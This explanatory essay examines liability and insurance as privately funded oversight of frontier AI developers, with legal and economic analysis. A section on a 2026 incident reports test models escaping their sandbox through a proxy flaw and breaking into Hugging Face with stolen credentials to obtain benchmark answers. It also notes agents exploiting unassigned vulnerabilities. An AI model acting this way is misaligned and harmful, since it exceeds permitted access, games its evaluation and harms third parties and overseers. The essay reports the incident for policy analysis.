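# Liability and insurance as privately funded oversight of frontier AI

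## What would it mean to oversee AI developers through liability and insurance?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several governments have set up public bodies to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Oversight through liability and insurance is a proposal to add a second group of overseers, who have money at stake. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer, and the developer would buy insurance against those lawsuits. Because the insurer would have to pay claims, it would check how carefully the developer works. The developer's insurance premiums would fund these checks.

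Insurers have overseen safety before, with boilers, cars and nuclear reactors. The case for having them do the same with AI starts with the small size of the public bodies that test it.

### The public testers

In the United States, overseeing AI developers is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. IFP, a Washington think tank, says a loan from another federal fund brings this year's money to about $15 million. IFP costed the center's official tasks one by one and put the full list at $84 million a year and a stripped-down version at $26 million. *NIST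 Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise the budget from $11 million to $28 million. If Congress agrees, that would be about enough for the stripped-down version.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Its funding is almost six times that of the American centre, including the centre's loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period. The institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tried. But the institute has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models, according to The New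 York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The AI Act gives the European Union's AI Office enforcement powers. The office employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that in August 2026 the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The policy group Pour Demain thinks the planned numbers are too low and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

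The developers operate on a much larger financial scale. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. When Britain announced a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity in October, OpenAI and Anthropic backed it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, three times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget.

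These comparisons make the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because a company's valuation is not its spending, and testing a system need not cost as much as building it. IFP's $84 million is a better measure. It is less than one per cent of $10 billion, and a rich government could afford it if it wanted to.

Pay is harder to fix. The British institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Political interference is also a risk, at least in Washington. The White House removed a newly chosen head of the American centre after four days in April 2026, and the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer. Developers also take part in the centre's testing voluntarily, according to NIST, its parent agency. Inspectors funded by insurance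 premiums would not depend on a yearly appropriation or a president's goodwill. An insurer could also pay experts market salaries, though premiums would have to cover them.

### From harm to inspection

Under this proposal, anyone harmed by an AI system would have a legal claim against its developer. Developers would buy insurance against such claims, either by choice or because the law required it. Because the insurer's own capital would be at risk while the policy ran, it would examine the developer before issuing the policy and monitor it afterwards, and it could make further coverage conditional on fixing problems. The developer's premiums would fund this oversight.

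The state keeps a role, though a less technical one. In Weil's version, the government sets the minimum insurance a developer must carry and checks that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary conduct rules. Officials don't need to judge which models are safe, because the insurer does that with its own specialists or an outside firm.

### A boiler and its insurer

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary commercial insurance and can be explained with a factory boiler. Weil counts boilers as a precedent because insurers built much of the inspection regime for them. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a factory runs a boiler next to a row of houses. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the boiler bursts and does $10 million of damage to the neighbours. A better safety valve would cost $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 4,000.

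The neighbours' right to compensation comes from tort law, which deals with wrongs that one private party does to another. Tort liability is the duty to pay that compensation, and private lawsuits enforce it. Under strict liability, the factory pays whether or not it took care, so the valve saves the owner $7,500 a year on average by reducing expected damages from $10,000 to $2,500. Under negligence, the factory pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. If the court accepts the valve as reasonable care, the saving is the same, because an owner without the valve owes an average of $7,500 a year for the explosions it would have prevented, and an owner with it owes nothing. An owner who can pay damages, and who compares them with the price of the valve, buys it under either rule.

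Suppose the factory, under strict liability, buys insurance. The premium is the price it pays for the policy. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $8 million, the factory must pay the last $2 million of a bad explosion itself. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the policy, such as an explosion that follows an earthquake. Before agreeing to a policy, the insurer assesses the boiler and decides whether to cover it, at what price and on what terms. This is called underwriting. Claims on this boiler will cost the insurer $8,000 a year on average, so it has to charge a higher premium than that. One explosion could still bankrupt a small insurer, so it buys insurance for its own losses, called reinsurance.

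If the owner has a policy whose premium stays the same whatever the owner does, the valve protects only the owner's own $2 million. That protection is worth $1,500 a year, and the valve costs $3,000, so the owner leaves it out. This is moral hazard, in which a policyholder has less reason to take care once an insurer bears the loss.

However, the same valve is worth $6,000 a year to the insurer, because it would cut average claims from $8,000 to $2,000. The insurer can take $4,000 off the premium of a factory that fits the valve and still have $2,000 left, part of which pays for someone to visit and check that the valve works. The factory and the insurer both gain, and the street becomes safer at no cost to the taxpayer.

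The main theoretical objection to this scheme is that the insurer only restored a precaution its own policy had discouraged, since the uninsured owner would have bought the valve anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses "net regulatory effect" to mean the reduction in harm that remains when an insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard its cover creates. On this account, insurers can have such an effect only where something has already distorted the firm's incentives. The standard example is an owner who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. Trout finds several more distortions among frontier developers, including a race for market share, safety research whose benefits spill over to competitors, and overconfidence in a young industry. If Trout is wrong about these distortions and developers already take about as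 much care as they should, insurance can still spread losses and compensate victims, but there is no reason to expect it to make AI safer.

### Where the chain can break

Oversight through insurance depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued this in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, responding to a panel advising California whose draft had suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to pay for the harm they cause others. Without liability, they replied, a developer has no reason to buy cover for harm to other people. Requiring it to buy cover does not help either, because the insurer bases the premium on the claims it expects to pay, which can be far smaller than the harm.

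In the boiler example, the insurer loses its incentive to press for the valve if legal obstacles let the neighbours win only one time in ten. The explosion is as likely and as destructive as before, but the insurer's average claims drop from $8,000 a year to $800. The valve now saves the insurer only $600 a year, too little to justify a part that costs $3,000. For AI, Weil and Arnold list several ways this could happen: gaps in existing law, safe harbours (statutes that shield a company from suits if it meets set conditions), federal law that overrides state law, and underenforcement.

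Weil and Arnold also explain why testing and disclosure could not replace liability. They argue that the science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this alone never aligned the interests of fossil fuel companies with everyone else's, because it put no price on emissions. The direct equivalent of an emissions price for AI would be a tax on risk, but nobody can measure the risk in advance, so developers have to pay damages after the harm occurs. This assumes that victims can trace a harm to a particular system, which Weil and Arnold think will generally be feasible. The assumption looks weaker in some cases, such as an anonymous cyberattack by someone running a freely downloadable model.

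Liability may also fail to lead developers to buy insurance, because a developer gains little by insuring against judgments too large for it to ever pay. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance.

An insurer with money at stake may still neglect inspection, because it can sometimes reduce claims more cheaply with lawyers than with engineers, as Trout (2026) concedes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

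Nor will the premium always pay for serious inspection, given that insurers have at times underpriced risks to win customers.

The insurer's capital also limits this arrangement. Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe that would exhaust that capital. Weil would therefore keep targeted public oversight for such risks, which would leave public testers with some of the work they now struggle to fund.

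### Who argues for it, and who doubts it

The theory is older than the AI industry. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) is a standard treatment of how liability rules change the care that people take. In the early 1990s Kyle Logue wrote about how to deal with wrongdoers who cannot pay. Logue and Omri Ben-Shahar argued in 2012 that insurers already do much of the work of regulators, by assessing safety measures and monitoring behaviour, and much of the work of courts, by verifying harm and determining who caused it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged this view in 2022 in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. Critics on this side point to insurers that failed to coordinate, or that helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information. Neither side denies that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how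 often and under what conditions.

Anat Lior took up the question for AI in 2021, and proposals became more specific from 2024. That year Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of the two main advocates, argued for using tort law against catastrophic AI risk. By July 2026 he was proposing mandatory insurance as an alternative to a bill in Congress under which developers would hire licensed private auditors.

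The other is Cristian Trout, who published a comparison with nuclear power in 2024 and the general framework in 2025. Trout declares a commercial interest through a job at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance and helps insurers price the risk. Trout says the research came before the job and the company did not pay for it. The company would still gain from a larger market for AI insurance, which matters wherever Trout's case rests on a judgement of how well insurers have performed.

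The leading sceptics are Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. In their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, they conclude from the record of cyber insurance that liability insurers probably will not price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce the risk. According to Trout's 2025 article, both sceptics and supporters think this insurance market will work badly without help from public policy.

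They disagree mostly about whether insurers can learn enough about a technology that changes this fast. Trout replies that testing an AI system by attacking it is at least cheap, unlike doing the same to a nuclear reactor. If insurers still cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, they could set crude premiums based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models. This would at least make expansion more expensive, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so the premiums would give neither a reason to add safeguards.

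## When must an AI developer pay for harm, and what does that make it do?

An insurer has reason to inspect a developer only if courts would make that developer pay for harm. In the United States, state judges have made most of the relevant law case by case, and it varies by state. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, covers negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only negligence clearly applies to AI developers so far.

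Victims can already sue without a new statute. People whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of injury owe others reasonable care, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this general duty exposes frontier developers to liability. No American law exempts software from this liability, as the policy writer Dean Ball notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from suits over what their users post, but it does not cover software in general.

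### What the victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an injury. The victim must prove that this is more than 50 per cent likely, as Lawfare explains.

A duty of care is usually easy to show for physical injury but much harder to show for financial loss and distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer gets nothing, because nobody can sue the model and the developer usually has no duty to protect others from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fix this by requiring developers to take care that their models do not do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

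To prove breach, the victim needs evidence of how the company tested and released the model, and the company holds most of it. Ramakrishnan proposes that in flagrant cases, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, as courts already allow for some other accidents. Developers have mostly defended themselves on breach, each saying it had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

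Causation has two parts. If a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model then gives someone dangerous advice, the victim must show that the advice caused the injury and that the tests would have made a difference, perhaps because the developer would have found and fixed the flaw. Weil thinks many victims will fail here because nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In one well-known federal case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Not every judge goes that far, so victims can't count on this reasoning.

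Under product liability, a victim would sometimes not have to prove carelessness, because a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. But courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one, while a California trial court held that social media platforms are not, though it let negligence claims against them proceed. In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot made by the start-up Character.AI was a product. Even if other courts agree, product liability generally covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover harm from a model that the developer uses internally or that thieves copy from its servers.

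The developer's responsibility is least clear when a user commits a crime with the model's help. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026). Courts have usually been reluctant to blame sellers for their customers' misconduct. Car dealers have no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. Some people in the AI industry think the maker of a general-purpose model should owe nothing for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible while accepting that the duty may need narrow limits. A developer should be liable if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have caught a user's obvious distress, but not merely because someone its model taught to program became a hacker.

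### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how these rules would apply when an AI system harms a third party without anyone telling it to.

OpenAI (2026) said it was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with a test called ExploitGym. To measure the most the models could do, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters it uses on public versions. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through a proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, used it to reach a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown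 flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and get the answers from its database. Along the way, they got into four accounts on other services. It took about a week for anyone to trace the attack to OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*.

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, followed by the owners of the four accounts. But Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for the collaboration. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 29 September that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI. California's computer-crime statute gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computers or data, so LASST will probably have to persuade the court that it can bring the case. A developer's business partners may have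 reasons not to sue it, and an insurer does not expect claims from victims who don't sue.

LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

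The law on autonomy removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A claim under the federal hacking statute would face a similar obstacle, because the statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. The question will probably come up again, because Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

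Hugging Face would not have to prove intent in a negligence claim. Causation would also be easier to prove than in most cyberattacks, since OpenAI has said its models carried out the attack. OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care, because it used an isolated test environment and nobody knew about the flaw in the proxy. Hugging Face could answer that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for a hacking test, and that OpenAI had been warned. In May, a paper on ExploitGym by researchers from OpenAI and other organisations had reported that agents looked for weaknesses outside their assigned task. GPT-5.5 solved 210 challenges, but 90 did not count because it had used a different vulnerability from the one assigned, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*. A jury could reasonably conclude from this that OpenAI should have built a stronger barrier.

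Hugging Face would find it harder to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. If its losses were mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, a court might treat them as purely financial and dismiss the claim. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would fit this case closely, because a person who did what the models did would have committed a crime. Product liability would probably not help, since OpenAI was testing the models internally.

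### Negligence or strict liability?

Some writers would let Hugging Face recover without any of this. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating the company that deploys a model as if it had done whatever the model did, so the law would treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would have courts apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to unusually dangerous activities. Weil also supports strict liability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, names two main weaknesses of current law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages.

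In the boiler example, negligence and strict liability gave the owner the same reason to fit the valve. Economists who prefer strict liability usually point to its effect on how much of a risky activity people undertake. A careful lorry driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk than one who takes the short route. No court would call the detour negligent, but under strict liability the driver would have to pay for the extra accidents.

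For AI, the equivalent choice is whether to release a model at all. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a release that, even with every reasonable precaution, will do an average of $150 million of harm to strangers. Under negligence, if the court looks only at precautions, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million, so it holds the model back. If the public would gain $20 million beyond what the developer earns, that is the right result, because the release would leave society $30 million worse off. But if the public would gain $80 million, strict liability has prevented a release that would have left society $30 million better off.

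Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with the first case, because some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, leaving no missing precaution for a court to identify. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find the release itself careless, just as Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had released a dangerous model because it couldn't make the model safer would invite punitive damages. This seems right for a flagrant risk, but it is less reassuring for a modest risk spread over millions of users, because a jury may find the release reasonable and leave the victims to bear the loss.

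Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability because it could lead to the second outcome, in which the public loses a useful model. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for all the harm from a bad medical answer but collect only part of the value of a good one. If it owed damages every time someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it would train the model to refuse such questions far too often. Weil proposes subsidising the useful kinds of AI development separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for training the model to refuse those questions, and that nobody could run a subsidy precise enough to do so.

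This objection is strongest when a model gives information to its users, and much weaker when a model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test. Strict liability for such break-ins would mainly encourage better containment, although it might also lead developers to run fewer tests, including some that are useful to the public. A rule limited to these break-ins would avoid most of the trouble over medical answers. But lawmakers would still have to say which behaviour it covered, and Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around "abnormally dangerous" capabilities.

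Insurance gives another reason to prefer strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Trout finds that oversight by insurers works best when liability is strict, exclusive (all claims go to one party), or both. Under strict liability, an insurer estimating future claims would not have to guess what a jury will later consider reasonable.

### What lawsuits bring to light

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were asking OpenAI for far more detail three days after it published its account of the breach. OpenAI promised a technical report and arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. But outsiders still depended on what the company chose to release.

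A lawsuit gives the company less choice about what to disclose. During discovery, before the trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Hugging Face's lawyers could ask for the test logs, the messages in which staff discussed switching off safeguards, and records of any earlier escapes. Public testers with no legal powers cannot force a developer to hand over such records.

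Discovery has exposed dangers in other industries. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private litigators' investigations helped bring about car recalls, and several studies finding that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. Negligence suits may reveal more than strict liability suits, because the plaintiff has to find out what the company did wrong. The difference may be small in practice, since evidence of bad conduct also raises the damages a jury awards.

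The first chatbot suits show how much plaintiffs want this kind of evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025, allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. These allegations were in the original complaint, so they can't have come from discovery, but discovery could show whether they are true.

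If a case settles, the public may never learn the answer. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and four related ones, so no jury will hear the evidence. Settlements often include confidentiality terms, and judges often let companies keep sensitive documents out of the public record. A settlement still costs the developer money, and its insurer can learn from the claim, but other developers and insurers learn much less.

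Lawsuits can also discourage companies from testing for dangers. A developer that tests for a danger and records the results may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff, and proof that it knew of the risk can lead to punitive damages. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive not to test. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be stronger for AI developers because, unlike makers of other dangerous products, they have no regulator that demands safety tests.

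The need to prove causation can also tempt developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check its logs to see who used it for a cyberattack. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used, so the developer can end up with fewer claims to pay. Under negligence, a jury might at least hold the choice of release against the developer. Strict liability doesn't discourage the choice in this way, because the developer's reasons for it are irrelevant.

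### Suits and statutes in December 2026

Most of the leading American cases concern chatbots and mental health. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits against the company followed on one day that November. In December 2025 another plaintiff sued over the death of a woman killed by her son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. Because she was not the chatbot's user, her case more closely resembles the harms to strangers that worry advocates of compulsory insurance. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI uses two of the usual defences, saying that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that Adam Raine already had a mental illness.

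Courts will examine causation and the limits of duty in these cases, but each involves only one death or a few. Insurers will learn little from them about how a court would rule after an attack on a power grid.

Legislators have also concentrated on chatbots. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed rights to sue for children harmed by such chatbots. California's ban on the autonomy defence is broader, covering any harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Those laws do not make developers pay victims, but a plaintiff could use a published framework to show that a company had ignored its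 own rules.

Judges often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, and the institute is preparing principles on civil liability for AI. Ramakrishnan is one of the project's reporters, along with Mark Geistfeld of New York University, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence may therefore influence courts more than an ordinary law review article would.

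The European Union has gone further on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove carelessness. Courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not let companies claim for their own losses, so a European company in Hugging Face's position could not have claimed under it.

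A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including claims that did not involve a defective product. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). People harmed when an AI system is misused, or when it escapes during testing, therefore still mostly depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

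### When the developer cannot pay

Even under a perfect liability rule, a company can't pay more than it has. Steven Shavell described the consequences in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that risk.

The precaution costs $300 million and is worth $500 million a year to society on average, because it removes a 0.05 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion. Under strict liability the precaution saves it 0.05 per cent of that, or $50 million, so it does not buy the precaution. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it already could not pay what it would owe.

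A developer's expected saving from the precaution is its assets multiplied by the reduction in risk. Since the precaution costs $300 million and reduces the risk by 0.0005, it pays for itself only if the developer has at least $600 billion in assets ($300 million divided by 0.0005).

Negligence can give the developer a stronger reason to take the precaution than strict liability does. If the court accepts the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing even when the disaster happens. The precaution then removes the whole 0.1 per cent chance of bankruptcy, which saves the developer $100 million a year instead of $50 million. It pays for itself once the developer has $300 billion. This assumes the court would make a careless developer pay for the entire disaster. If the developer owed only for the part of the risk that the precaution would have removed, as in the boiler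 example, negligence would give it no stronger reason than strict liability.

| What the developer stands to lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence, at best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $131 billion | $65.5 million | $131 million |
| $300 billion | $150 million | $300 million |
| $600 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
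| $900 billion | $450 million | $900 million |

Ramakrishnan uses this advantage to argue for negligence, giving the example of a developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 per cent. If the advanced programme counts as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because it avoids liability for $50 million, while the basic one would cost an average of $60 million, including the 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, it is cheaper for the developer to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The comprehensive programme would be best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents an average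 of $800 million more in damage. Negligence therefore encourages developers to take moderately expensive precautions, but not the most expensive ones.

The $131 billion in the table is the amount Anthropic had on hand. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this figure in its analysis of the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The amount is more than the $100 billion in the example, but still far too little to make the precaution worthwhile. Anthropic had also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers might compete with disaster victims for the same money.

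The owners could lose more than cash, however, because a judgment that bankrupted the company could make their shares worthless. If they counted the full $900 billion that Anthropic may be worth, the precaution would save them $450 million a year and they would buy it. Part of that value would probably vanish after a disaster even if nobody sued, as customers left and governments stepped in. Owners who take that prospect seriously have a reason to be careful even without liability. But it would not give victims any more money, and the owners of a smaller developer have less to lose. At a company worth $20 billion, the same precaution would save the owners $10 million a year.

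## How do insurers monitor the firms they cover, and when does that reduce harm?

Even a developer that could never pay for a disaster can pay an annual premium, and if precautions lower that premium, the developer has a reason to take them before anything goes wrong. This only works if the insurer can tell careful clients from careless ones. Insurers have developed many ways to do this and to press careless clients to change.

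### Buying a precaution with a discount

Suppose a chemical company's accidents lead to an average of $10 million a year in claims, all of which its insurer pays, and new equipment costing $2 million a year would halve that. If the premium is the same either way, the company goes without the equipment, as the boiler's owner did. If the insurer offers to cut the premium by $3 million a year in return for installing it, the company buys the equipment and ends up $1 million a year better off. The insurer pays out $5 million less in claims, so after the premium cut it has $2 million a year left for inspectors and profit.

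The company would gain even more by taking the discount without buying the equipment. If the only penalty is losing the discount, the insurer has to catch more than two cheats in three to deter this, because a cheat that escapes one time in three keeps an average of $1 million, the same as an honest client. The insurer needs fewer inspections if it can also refuse to pay the claims of a client that lied.

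Insurers can also leave the company with part of its own losses, through a deductible (a fixed amount the client pays on each claim) or a percentage share. If the company paid 40 per cent of every claim, halving its accidents would save it $2 million, the price of the equipment. With any larger share it would buy the equipment without an inspection, but it would also have much less insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore describe deductibles as an absence of insurance rather than a way for insurers to reduce risk. Trout thinks this is misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

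### From boilers to airbags

Boiler insurance is the classic case of insurers monitoring by inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold factory owners regular inspections along with insurance against explosions. Boilers suited this arrangement because an inspector could see corrosion or a jammed valve, the owner could usually fix it for far less than the cost of an explosion, and it was clear afterwards which boiler had failed. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but manufacturers also improved their materials and designs and states passed boiler laws, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the insurers.

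Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue collected many later examples in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) and a shorter Cato Institute version, *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation*. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants, and product liability insurers review a manufacturer's designs, quality controls and warning labels. Inspectors often give advice as well, and insurers that cover workplace injuries advise employers on how to arrange the workplace and train staff.

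Household insurers commonly give discounts to customers who take steps to reduce losses. Car insurers have often taken 20 per cent off the premium of a driver who installs Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. In Florida, homeowners pay less if they fit clips that hold the roof on in a hurricane. Insurers also use experience rating, raising or lowering a client's premium according to its past claims.

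Insurers sometimes make a precaution a condition of cover. Some property insurers, for example, insist on stricter safety standards than the local building code. An insurer can also refuse to cover a client. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) points out that most people can't get a mortgage without home insurance, and most states don't let anyone drive without liability cover. Refusal is powerful in these cases because a lender or a law requires the insurance. An AI developer that isn't required to have insurance could carry on without it.

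Insurers often check a client's application answers only after the client makes a claim, because verifying every answer on every application would be expensive. If the insurer finds that the client lied about something important, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that this invites abuse, since an insurer could deliberately ask vague questions to have an excuse later, but they think courts can deal with that by penalising the worst offenders.

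American car insurers also fund research through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. It did so long before the government had its own ratings. The insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags too. Trout credits these efforts with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though seat belts, better roads and better medicine also helped.

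Insurers do not always gain when risks fall, because people who face less risk buy less insurance. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) warns that insurers could profit by working together to keep risks high, including through lobbying. Other scholars dispute this, and insurers have done the opposite, for example by campaigning for airbags.

### Safer than what?

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurers can often regulate better than the government. An insurer has detailed data on accidents and loses money when it misjudges a risk, while an official's salary doesn't depend on judging it correctly. Insurers also compete, so one that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can offer lower premiums and win customers. And an insurer can offer a discount for taking a precaution, whereas a regulator must either require it or not. If the discount is $3 million, a company that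 can install the safety equipment for $2 million will do so, and one that would have to spend $4 million will not.

Abraham and Schwarcz reply that a company without insurance would have bought the equipment anyway, an objection that also applied to the boiler valve. They also doubt that insurers have much reason to do more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates. If an insurer spends money teaching a client to be safer, a rival without that expense can offer the client a lower premium.

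The best measurement of the effect of monitoring comes from car insurance. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could opt to plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded their mileage, night driving, speed and braking, and good scores earned a discount later. Jin and Vasserman compared claims from the same drivers with and without the device, and found that drivers became 30 per cent safer, on average, while the insurer was monitoring them.

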